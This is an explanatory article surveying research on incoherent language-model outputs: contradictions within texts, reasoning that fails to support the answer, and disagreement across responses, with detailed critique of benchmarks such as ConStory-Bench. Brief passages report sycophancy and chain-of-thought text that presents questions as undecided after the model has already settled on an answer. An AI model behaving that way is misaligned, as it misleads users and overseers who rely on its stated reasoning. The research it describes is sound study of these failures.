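# Incoherent outputs from language models: contradictions within a text, between reasoning and answer, and across responses

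## Kinds of incoherence and two meanings of faithfulness

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. Its outputs are incoherent when they contradict themselves or each other. Two sentences of one answer may conflict, the written reasoning may lead to a different result from the final answer, or the answers to two questions may be incompatible. Researchers study incoherence for two reasons. A reader can often spot it without knowing the right answer, which makes it a sign of error that is easy to check. Some researchers also take it as evidence that the reasoning a model writes down is not the process that produced its answer. Researchers in both lines of work describe failures of "faithfulness", but they mean different things by the word.

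### Four failures on one problem

A juggler has 16 balls, half of which are golf balls. If half of those golf balls are blue, how many blue golf balls does the juggler have? The answer is 4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this problem to introduce step-by-step reasoning. The incoherent responses below are illustrations, not real model outputs.

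- Contradiction within a text: the response begins with "eight of the balls are golf balls" and two sentences later takes half of "the six golf balls".
- Mismatch between reasoning and answer: the steps run 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4, and the last line reads "The answer is 8."
- Disagreement between answers to the same question: one run gives 4, and a second run on exactly the same words gives 8. A paraphrase, meaning a rewording that asks for the same information, can have the same effect.
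- Conflict between answers to linked questions: the model answers 4, and when the user asks how many golf balls are not blue, it answers 12. Since half of the golf balls are blue, the two numbers have to be equal.

A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true when read in the same sense and about the same time. "The juggler has 16 balls" and "the juggler has 15 balls" are compatible if one rolled away in between. Contradictory statements can also both be false, as "there are 8 blue golf balls" and "there are 2" are here. A set of outputs is consistent when all of them can be true together. This is a weaker property than being correct, since a model that wrongly answers 8 every time is still consistent. Some papers use "self-consistency" to mean something else. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024), for example, uses it for sampling many solutions and keeping the most frequent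 answer, which is more clearly called majority voting.

A reader can find a contradiction within a text, or a mismatch between reasoning and answer, in a single response. Disagreement and conflict across responses are harder to notice, since each response may read well alone. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answer towards the user's stated opinion. Each conversation looks coherent, and a reader can see the fault only by comparing two of them.

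### How models write and how researchers check

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models generate text. During training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The pick is usually random, because text that sticks to the most probable sequences is often surprisingly poor. Raising a setting called temperature makes the pick more random by flattening the probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

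Each response drawn in this way is a sample. Two samples can differ at one token and then reach different answers, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering 4 and a 20% chance of answering 8. Two independent samples then disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32), with the same model and question. Randomness alone can therefore make a model inconsistent, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr note in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Averaging several outputs reduces the problem, though they add that nobody should trust a model for high-stakes decisions if chance alone often makes it illogical.

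A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Wang and colleagues describe eliciting one either by showing the model a few worked examples or by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write the chain without such a prompt. The tokens of the answer depend on the chain, as they do on all earlier text, but the answer doesn't have to follow logically from the steps, so a model can write "8 / 2 = 4" and then "The answer is 8".

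Researchers who look for contradictions in bulk mostly rely on two tools. One is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "Eight of the balls are golf balls" entails "some of the balls are golf balls", contradicts "six of the balls are golf balls", and is neutral towards "the juggler is tired". *MoCoRP* (2025) applies a model for this task to chatbots with an assigned persona, pairing the persona's sentences with the chatbot's reply. Natural language inference can also compare answers to different questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes ConCoRD, a method that generates several candidate answers to each question and estimates how strongly pairs of answers conflict. A constraint solver then uses these estimates to select the best answer to each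 question.

Checking statements in pairs can miss contradictions among three or more statements. For example, "there are 16 balls", "half of the balls are golf balls" and "there are six golf balls" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true together.

The other tool is a model judge, a language model that labels a model's outputs according to written instructions. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) includes the instructions for one. The judge receives a mathematics question, reference solutions and a model's solution. If the final answer is wrong, the judge must find the earliest sentence that makes the reasoning go wrong and give it one of two labels. One label is for a sentence that contradicts the conditions of the problem or an earlier conclusion, and the other is for a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem. Under these instructions, the judge does not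 label a solution that contradicts itself but reaches the correct final answer.

Judges are also language models, and are prone to the incoherence they are used to detect. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares a judge's verdict on several rules at once with the verdict implied by its separate answers on each rule, and reports that models tend to have high rates of inconsistency between the two. A model judge's count of contradictions therefore partly reflects the judge's own incoherence.

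### Incoherence as a kind of hallucination

Hallucination is the usual term for output that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. Earlier work, mostly on tasks such as summarising, had split it into output that contradicts the source text and output that the source cannot confirm. Neither half had an obvious place for a text that conflicts with itself. Huang and colleagues proposed a different split for general-purpose models. A factuality hallucination conflicts with known facts about the world or cannot be verified against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination diverges from what the user supplied, or lacks consistency within itself. They divide faithfulness hallucinations into three types:

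- Instruction inconsistency: the output departs from what the user asked for. Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model replies that the capital is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: the output conflicts with text that the user supplied. The supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary places it in mountain ranges.
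- Logical inconsistency: the output contradicts itself. Huang and colleagues write that this is "often observed in reasoning tasks", both among the reasoning steps and between the steps and the final answer. They attach no figure to "often".

Their example of logical inconsistency is the equation 2x + 3 = 11. The model subtracts 3 to get 2x = 8, divides by 2, and concludes that x = 3. (In their prose the wrong final answer has become x = 4, which happens to be the correct solution. Human authors contradict themselves too.)

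Logical inconsistency in this sense includes contradictions within a text and mismatches between reasoning and answer. It excludes disagreement between samples and conflict between linked answers, because the definition applies only within a single piece of generated content. The taxonomy therefore covers only two of these four kinds of incoherence.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same split with eleven finer categories. Its "internal inconsistency" has two parts. The first, contradiction within output content, covers "contradictory statements or flawed reasoning", and the paper explicitly maps it onto Huang and colleagues' logical inconsistency. An example is a recipe that introduces a White Grapefruit Mule and ends with "Enjoy your Red Grapefruit Mule!" The second, structural incoherence, covers repetitive or disjointed text, such as an ingredient list that includes the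 same quarter cup of milk twice. Repetition does not make any two statements incompatible, so it is not incoherence in the sense used here.

The words "or flawed reasoning" widen the class considerably, since reasoning can be bad without any contradiction. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) widens it in a similar way. It restates the three types, then illustrates logical inconsistency with a model that gives 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5. The answer is wrong, since the correct value is 30, but the response is a single number and so can't contradict itself.

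For mathematical reasoning, Li and colleagues define a logical inconsistency as a conflict between the current step and previous steps, and a calculation error as an incorrect calculation that external information or tools can expose. Separating the two is better, but some errors fit both definitions. Going from 2x = 8 to x = 3 is a calculation error, since 8 / 2 is not 3, but it also contradicts the previous step. An arithmetic error tends to create a contradiction in the text when the model shows its work, but not when it gives only the result. Published rates of "logical inconsistency" therefore depend partly on which label the annotators preferred and how much of its work the model wrote out.

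### Faithfulness as a property of explanations

Research on explaining models uses "faithfulness" in a different sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people, and warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In such a case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive while failing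 to capture the computations that influenced the output.

A text contains a faithfulness hallucination when it is inconsistent with other text (the instruction, the supplied passage, or the rest of the output). An explanation is faithful when it accurately describes a process inside the model. Two cases show that neither property determines the other.

A model might answer the juggler problem with "16 / 2 = 8, 8 / 2 = 4, the answer is 4" when it had in effect settled on 4 before writing a word, perhaps because the problem was in its training data. The text doesn't contradict itself, but it is wrong as an account of how the model got to 4. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found something close to this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. At successive points in a chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways.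 They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They cut the chain off and made the model answer at once. They also gave the chain so far to another language model, which judged from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from early on, long before the text revealed a conclusion. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose over the chain, with a value near zero meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, the values were 0.435 and 0.227. Even when a probe can read the answer early, the later steps might have served as a check. Still, on easy questions,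 the model had in most cases already settled on an answer while the text presented the question as undecided.

A response might say in one line that there are 8 blue golf balls and in another that there are 4, withdraw neither claim, and end on 4. If the model's computation carried both values until the last moment, this contradictory text is an accurate account of the computation. Removing the contradiction would make the text more plausible but less faithful.

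Jacovi and Goldberg's definition allows for this. They insist that a method should interpret wrong predictions just as well as right ones, and that nobody should test faithfulness against human ideas of what the model ought to do. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar definition by Camburu, in which a faithful explanation describes how the model decided and need not be a good argument for solving the task.

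The evidence for this second case is thinner. Boppana and colleagues looked for points where a chain of thought backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden realisation. These appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed large shifts in internal confidence, which suggests that they reflected real uncertainty. The results were inconsistent on whether these points coincided with the shifts. Backtracking is also not quite contradiction, because a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" has withdrawn the earlier statement.

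A careful reader can find a contradiction by reading the text, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so leaves something out. Contradiction is not a matter of degree, because two statements either can both be true or cannot.

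Wang and colleagues observe that many researchers confuse the two meanings, and they cite Huang and colleagues' definition as an example of the other sense. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) use both meanings in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. Their chapter on hallucination counts text that conflicts with the model's earlier output as a faithfulness hallucination, while their chapter on explainability defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's internal workings. Both usages are legitimate, but a reader who applies the first meaning to the second chapter will conclude that a model that contradicts itself must be misreporting its reasoning. That conclusion needs a separate argument. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) contends that many supposed tests of faithful explanation measure only whether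 a model's outputs agree.

### The general form of a consistency requirement

Most checks across responses require that when inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs are related in a matching way. If two questions are paraphrases, their answers must mean the same thing. If one event cannot happen without another, its probability must not exceed the other's. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Whether or not that number is accurate, the forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The approach derives from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that checks whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program.

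Fluri and colleagues require the matching relation to be one that the correct answers must satisfy, whether or not those answers are known. A violation therefore proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, though not which one. Proving that a model is consistent on all inputs is usually infeasible, but a single counterexample is enough to prove that it is inconsistent.

Pres and colleagues state the pattern more broadly. Their related inputs include the same request from users with different opinions, and their matching relations include agreement in values as well as in facts. This also covers sycophancy and much else, but a clash no longer guarantees that one of the outputs is false, because two value judgements can clash without either being false.

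For factual statements, the matching relation can safely require only that the model never marks two contradictory inputs as both true. Pres and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that the model's verdicts on the two inputs should also contradict each other, one "true" and the other "false". This works in their example, where the model has just learned that one of the statements is true, but it is too strict as a general rule. "The juggler has 8 blue golf balls" and "the juggler has 2" contradict each other, yet a model can mark both as false without making a mistake.

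## Contradictions inside one long text

A reader has to remember two passages to notice that they contradict each other. Language models now write stories and reports long enough that few readers will, so researchers have built automatic checkers. Published contradiction rates for similar tasks differ by a factor of ten or more. Researchers disagree about what counts as a contradiction, and the checkers miss many of them.

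### What counts as a contradiction

A text contradicts itself when it asserts two incompatible statements and withdraws neither. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use nearly this definition in *Beyond Correctness*, where they look for incompatible claims about the same object or value, under the same conditions, that the answer leaves unresolved. Under the judging instructions in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a factual error alone does not count as a contradiction.

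Suppose a report gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and three pages later it reads "Correction: the bridge opened in 1934." The correction replaces the first date, so there is no contradiction, although the author should have gone back and fixed the earlier passage. Without the word "correction", the two dates would contradict each other.

Facts can also change. A character with brown hair in chapter 2 and grey hair in chapter 30 may have aged. If the two chapters are a day apart and the character hasn't dyed their hair, the text contradicts itself, but the reader has to know that hair doesn't turn grey overnight to see it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests whether models can spot plot holes, points out that many continuity errors only appear once the reader adds common sense, so checking a story's explicit statements against each other is not enough.

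A text can contain contradictory statements without being incoherent if the writer doesn't assert both of them. In a novel, an unreliable narrator may swear that he never left the house, and his muddy boots may later reveal that he lied. The novelist asserts only that the narrator said it. Similarly, a mathematician who writes "suppose that the square root of 2 is a fraction" is not asserting it, and the proof works by deriving a contradiction from it. Deliberate contradictions are hard to tell from errors in fiction, because a model that fails to stay consistent with an earlier detail can produce exactly the same sentences as a lying narrator.

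Hedging weakens a contradiction and sometimes removes it. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1934" can both be true, because probable things are sometimes false. "Almost certainly 1932" and "almost certainly 1934" do conflict, since the same evidence cannot support both. Some benchmarks also count a shift in tone as a contradiction, such as a pratfall in the middle of a solemn funeral, which may be bad writing but doesn't make any statement false.

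### How ConStory-Bench works

The most detailed study of contradictions in long model-written texts is ConStory-Bench, presented in *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Li, Guo and colleagues had a language model, o4-mini, turn stories from seven public collections into 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The model being tested has to invent a story from a minimal setup in 751 of the requests (one is about a dog that has lived on table scraps and has to start a strict diet), continue an opening in 432, expand an outline in 422, and fill in the middle between a given beginning and ending in 395.

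The benchmark sorts errors into five classes with 19 subtypes.

| Class | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | conflicting dates; conflicting durations; being in two places at once; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | contradictory memories; knowledge a character could not have; unexplained changes in skill; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | broken rules of the story's world; broken social norms; conflicting geography |
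| Facts and details | changed appearance; confused names; mismatched numbers |
| Narrative and style | confused perspective; inconsistent tone; shifts of style |

At least six of the 19 subtypes can occur without two incompatible statements. A mystery that the story drops is a loose end, and so is a forgotten ability that would have saved the hero. The three style subtypes hardly affect the totals for the best models. But effects without causes and abandoned plot elements belong to the timeline class, one of the two largest, and the main table does not list them separately.

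The checker, again o4-mini, works in four stages. It first scans the story with a separate prompt for each class and extracts passages that look likely to conflict. It then compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, the type of error and its reasoning. Finally, it puts these records into a standard report with the exact position of each quotation, so that a person can look up the alleged contradiction.

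### Same number of errors, very different density

A longer story has more chances to go wrong, so Li, Guo and colleagues divide by length. For each story,

error density = errors / (words / 10,000),

and a model's score is the average of this figure over its stories. GPT-5 and GPT-4o show what a difference the division makes.

| Model | Errors per story | Average words | Density from these averages | Published density |
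|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.09 | 9,050 | 0.09 / 0.905 = 0.099 | 0.113 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 1,241 | 0.09 / 0.1241 = 0.725 | 0.711 |

The last two columns differ because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages, and because 0.09 is rounded. Rounding alone could explain the gap for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. The worked example in the paper's appendix divides total errors by total words instead of using the paper's formula. This gives 1.83 for the example's five stories, while the formula would give 1.43.

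GPT-5 and GPT-4o each made about one detected error in every eleven stories, but GPT-5 wrote about seven times as much. The prompts asked for at least 8,000 words, and GPT-4o avoided contradictions largely by writing less than that.

Density is zero for any flawless story, whether it has 800 words or 8,000, so the benchmark has a second score that takes length into account. It is calculated by dividing each story's word count by one plus its number of errors, ranking the models on each prompt, and averaging each model's ranks. This method heavily favors long stories. A 9,050-word story with one error gets 4,525 points, while a perfect story of 1,241 words gets only 1,241. LongWriter-Zero and Grok-4 have almost the same density (0.669 and 0.670), but LongWriter-Zero writes nearly five times as much and has an average rank of 5.45 against Grok-4's 13.38. GPT-5 comes first on both scores, with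 an average rank of 3.05.

Of the 21 systems in the main table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the second-lowest error density at 0.305, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the third-lowest at 0.520. Three open models, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2, are close behind at 0.528 to 0.541, and LongAlign-13B has the highest at 3.664. Most of the errors involve facts and timelines. Most models did worst when writing a story from scratch. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a density of 0.670 on that task and 0.387 when continuing an opening. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

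### How much the checker misses

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors in total. The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 were planted, so it found 55% of the planted errors and 88% of its reports were right. It did worst on errors in the style class, finding 35% of them.

Two professional web novelists read the same stories and found 13.9% of the errors on average. The paper concludes that the checker substantially outperforms human experts. But the novelists were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, which is too fast to check continuity carefully. The result therefore shows little about how the checker compares with careful readers.

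If the same rates held for errors that models make naturally, the true number would be about 1.6 times the reported one (0.884 / 0.55). Applying the same factor to every model would raise the densities without changing the ranking. The ranking could change only if the checker misses a larger share of errors in some models' stories than in others', and the obvious reason it might is that the stories differ in length. GPT-5 would probably still rank ahead of GPT-4o, because erasing its lead would require the share of errors caught in its stories to be less than a sixth of the share caught in GPT-4o's. But a modest difference in the share missed would swap Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6, whose densities are 0.520 and 0.528 and whose stories average 8,929 and 4,949 words.

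False alarms may be a bigger problem than the 88% suggests. The paper prints five of the checker's finds as representative, one for each class, and on the quoted sentences alone three of them look doubtful:

- A narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house and later describes a night when it was full of life. The checker reports a contradiction, but this reads like a memory of an earlier time.
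- A hitchhiker says that he started at 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later that he has been at it for about six years. The checker took the first remark to mean ten years of hitchhiking. It dates the start to around 1990, which fits if the conversation takes place in 1996.
- A first-person narrator describes a cabin trembling under another character's grief, and the checker reports a switch to the third person. First-person narrators are allowed to describe cabins.

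The other two are better, and one is beyond dispute because a man with blue eyes later has emerald eyes that match his twin's. Planted errors tend to be this obvious.

Changing the judge changes the numbers far more than any of these corrections do. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used the same error classes with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They point out that the released ConStory-Bench code counts the error subtypes that appear in a story, so three changes of eye colour count once. This method gave densities of 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on stories of about 10,000 words written in one go. Counting every reported contradiction gave 8.0 and 9.3.

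It is hard to believe that GPT-5.6 Luna contradicts itself almost fifty times as often as GPT-5. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *ConWriter*, following the official ConStory-Bench protocol, and got a density of 1.07 on stories averaging 4,500 words. Differences in length and prompts may explain part of the sixfold gap between the two studies, but the judge is the most likely cause. Comparisons between models under one judge are informative, but the absolute rate at which models contradict themselves in fiction is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

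### Why errors do not grow as fast as the number of pairs

A text with n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of claims. Forty claims make 780 pairs and 200 make 19,900, so comparing every pair becomes impractical in a long document. Sorting the claims into classes and comparing only within each class reduces the work. If 200 claims fell evenly into five classes, this would take 5 × 780 = 3,900 comparisons, but it can miss contradictions between classes, such as one between a character's age and a date.

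If every pair had the same chance of clashing, contradictions would also multiply by 25. Li, Guo and colleagues instead found that errors grow roughly linearly with length. They report correlations between length and errors of 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These correlations don't establish that the growth is linear, because a curve can also produce a correlation of 0.97. If errors equaled the square of the length, the correlation over lengths 1 to 8 would be 0.976.

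Better evidence comes from Wan and Chen, who compared stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. They asked the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting claims fell in roughly the last 10,000 words, while using everything before as evidence. If every pair of claims were equally likely to conflict, the last 10,000 words of a 100,000-word story would contain about 19 times as many contradictions as a 10,000-word story, because each new claim could also clash with the 90,000 words before it. For a system that writes chapter by chapter and carries forward a running summary, the density of individual contradictions rose 29% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 9.2 to 11.8) and 41% with GPT-5.6 Luna (from 6.7 to 9.4). For a system that tracked characters, past events and unfulfilled promises in a structured record, it rose 13% and 6% respectively.

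This is probably because most pairs of claims are unrelated. A sentence about Dorian's eyes can usually contradict only other sentences about his eyes. A longer story mostly adds new people, places and events, so the number of earlier claims that a new sentence could contradict grows much more slowly than the story.

Missed errors also flatten the curve. When Wan and Chen had the judge read whole stories by an earlier version of their system, the measured error density fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and fell further by 100,000 words. The writing had not improved, but the judge was failing to list every error. In a separate test with planted contradictions, they found no loss of recall across 100,000 words of preceding text. So a judge can notice that a late passage conflicts with an early fact, but it can't list every contradiction in a whole novel. The same failure could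 have made growth in ConStory-Bench look more linear than it was, though its stories are much shorter.

Small samples can hide a trend in error density as texts get longer. *ConWriter* used 20 prompts at each of two target lengths, 3,000 and 6,000 words. From the shorter length to the longer, density rose from 0.47 to 1.20 for Qwen3-32B and fell from 0.97 to 0.48 for DeepSeek-V3.2. At 3,000 words, one error in one story changes a model's average by about 0.17, and Qwen3.5-Plus's entire score of 0.166 comes from a single error.

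*When Stories Evolve* (2026) measures when the first contradiction appears in simulated stories of 20 steps. Among stories with a contradiction by step 20, the first one appeared by step 10 in 63.1% of those from a group of Qwen models and 43.9% of those from a group of frontier models. If the risk were the same at every step, at least half of the first contradictions would appear by step 10, because fewer stories would still be free of contradictions in the later steps. The frontier models' risk may therefore rise as the story goes on. A 10-step test would have missed 56% of their first contradictions.

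### Where errors appear

ConStory-Bench also records where each contradiction occurs. For six of the seven subtypes in its position table, the story establishes the original fact 20% to 24% of the way through on average and contradicts it 34% to 49% of the way through. The average distance between the two points is 23% to 31% of the story's length, and is largest for conflicting geography. For the seventh subtype, confusions of perspective, the average distance is 4.7%, because these usually happen within a scene.

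This is earlier than chance would predict. If contradictions fell between random pairs of sentences, the later sentence would on average come two thirds of the way through. Stories may state most of their checkable facts near the start. The checker may also be better at catching contradictions in the first half than in the second, and the position data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

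Studies of factual accuracy have found more errors later in long texts. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, and found that later sentences were less factual and contained more unsupported claims. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that statements unfaithful to the source were concentrated near the end of long summaries. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) broke responses into individual facts and found that a smaller share were correct in longer responses. It also tested whether a long preceding text caused this, and found that newly written responses were just as accurate after a long context as after a short one.

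These results concern factual errors rather than contradictions. A false sentence late in a text doesn't contradict anything earlier if its subject has not come up before. The decline in accuracy therefore gives little reason to expect contradictions to cluster near the end, and they did not do so in ConStory-Bench.

Li, Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty about its next word could signal errors. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, in bits. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when its probability is split evenly between two tokens. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.07 over whole stories and 1.28 in the passages with errors, which is 19% higher. In a 30-billion-parameter model, it rose by 12%, from 1.14 to 1.28.

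They conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and suggest triggering a check whenever entropy is high. Two averages are not enough to support this. Contradictory passages are full of names, dates and colours, where a model has many plausible options even when it makes no mistake. A fairer test would compare them with correct sentences of the same kind. It is also unknown how many false alarms such a trigger would cause, and in a 9,000-word story with 0.09 errors on average, almost every alarm would be false.

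### An earlier method that asks the model again

Before models routinely wrote 10,000 words at a time, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) avoided the pair problem in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. They asked the model to write a sentence again and compared the two versions, instead of comparing the sentence with the rest of the text.

One of their examples is a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman by ChatGPT. It contains the sentence "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." The method then takes three steps:

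1. Trigger. A small program extracts the relation in the sentence (he; was born; when and where) and deletes the last part. ChatGPT receives the preceding text and the incomplete relation, and has to write a sentence that fills the gap. It writes that he was born in 1960.
2. Detect. A model sees both sentences with their context, explains whether they contradict each other, and then answers yes or no. Here it answers yes.
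3. Revise. The model removes the conflicting information and keeps the rest. The new sentence says that Freeman was born in the United States.

Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong, and the revision replaced a false sentence with a vaguer true one. If ChatGPT had generated 1955 both times, the error would have remained in the text.

The trigger step deletes one part of the relation, which keeps the model on the same subject but allows its output to contradict the original sentence. If asked to rephrase the sentence, the model would mostly return the same date, and if asked only to continue the text, it might write about something else.

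Mündler and colleagues applied this method to 360 descriptions of 30 subjects by four models. They triggered a contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's, 19.0% of Llama 2's and 22.9% of Vicuna's. These percentages count sentences contradicted by a second sample for the same context, so they measure disagreement between samples rather than contradictions within a description. The Freeman biography, for example, gives only 1955, so a reader would see no contradiction. Mündler and colleagues state that their method does not compare sentences at different positions.

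The method worked well for what it measures. With ChatGPT as the detector, 84% of the contradictions it reported in ChatGPT's text were real, and it found 83% of the contradictions that human annotators had identified. Revision removed 89.5% of the contradictions with little damage to fluency. The method also caught contradictions that a web search could not settle, since annotators could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions from online text. The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of sentences, but each request includes the preceding text. Even for descriptions averaging under ten sentences, detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the text, and revision used 90 times as many. In 2023 that cost four or five cents per description.

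### Reports, contracts and other non-fiction

Fiction is convenient for research because the story itself determines what is true in it. Contradictions matter more in reports, but researchers have measured them less there.

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that search the web and write illustrated or text-only reports, giving them 100 research tasks. GPT-5.2 looked for factual and logical contradictions within each report and converted their number into a grade out of 100, which is not the percentage of the text free of contradictions. The average grades ranged from 76.2 to 92.4. The system with the best overall score had the lowest consistency grade. It was one of the researchers' own systems, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5; the same model with ordinary web search got 84.0. The researchers' system writes section by section, and the input for each new section includes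 only the titles, summaries and headings of the earlier ones. If a figure appears in the body of section 2 but not in its summary, the model doesn't have it when writing section 5. This could explain the difference in grades, but the study doesn't test it.

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, had three trained annotators compare pairs of research reports on eight aspects of their logic. Reports that often lost these comparisons had three recurring faults, one of which was making claims that were plausible individually but inconsistent across the document. The annotators agreed least about this aspect, internal consistency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.35 with general instructions and 0.42 with instructions specific to each pair of reports, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 on the other seven aspects. A contradiction ought to be more clear-cut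 than, say, whether the evidence is sufficient, but an annotator can judge the evidence by reading one passage. To agree about a contradiction, all three have to notice the same two passages, which may be many pages apart.

Wang, Wang and colleagues counted contradictions in more recent models' answers to 2,415 questions about images. GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in 0.75% of its final answers when it answered directly and in 0.14% when it reasoned first. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 1.18% and 0.44%. Reasoning first did not help the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose rate rose from 27% to 34%. The researchers chose questions that tend to provoke bad answers, which raises all these rates. They also left out contradictions within the reasoning trace, or within reasoning that leaked into the answer, which lowers them. The judge that labeled the contradictions was unreliable too, as human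 annotators confirmed only 54% of those it reported in a separate set of responses.

Judges have similar trouble with whole documents. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) used a collection in which people had marked the self-contradictory documents. GPT-4o, an old model by now, recognised 77% to 88% of them, but it also flagged 28% to 30% of the consistent ones. If 10 out of 100 documents contained a contradiction, GPT-4o would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false.

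Splitting a long document among several agents makes it easier to process, but the agents can then read every page without any of them seeing both halves of a contradiction. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted 16 contradictions in an investment fund prospectus, a software licence agreement and two technical specifications, one of them for a clinical platform. Each contradiction spans two distant sections, neither of which is wrong on its own, and each document is too long to fit in one agent's share. The study also includes clean versions of the same documents to count false alarms.

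How much a contradiction harms the reader depends on what the document is for. Someone who notices that Dorian's eyes have changed colour loses some trust in the author and reads on. If a prospectus gives the annual fee as 0.8% in the summary and 1.2% in the fee schedule, an investor who reads only the summary may unknowingly act on the wrong fee. One who reads both has to ask the fund which figure is binding. If a clinical document gives two conflicting doses of a drug, the same uncertainty could injure someone. In a mathematical proof, anything can be derived from two lemmas that contradict each other, so an argument that depends on both proves nothing.

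## Reasoning that does not lead to the answer given

A model can write reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, or to none, and then give the right one. Checking only the answer misses this problem. It is common in small open models, and training that rewards only correct answers often makes it worse.

### What counts as a mismatch

Written reasoning can fail to lead to the answer in three ways:

- Two steps clash. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*. The question is who "she" is in the sentence "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." The model wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, and then that "she" refers to the cleaner.
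- The steps support a different answer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, showed a model a photo and asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. The reasoning ended with the trailer. The model answered "traffic cone", which is correct.
- The steps support no answer. The same model saw five buildings made of cubes and had to find the one that nobody could make from a given building by moving a single cube. It reasoned that this was impossible for all five, which gives no reason to prefer any of them, and answered A. The correct answer is C.

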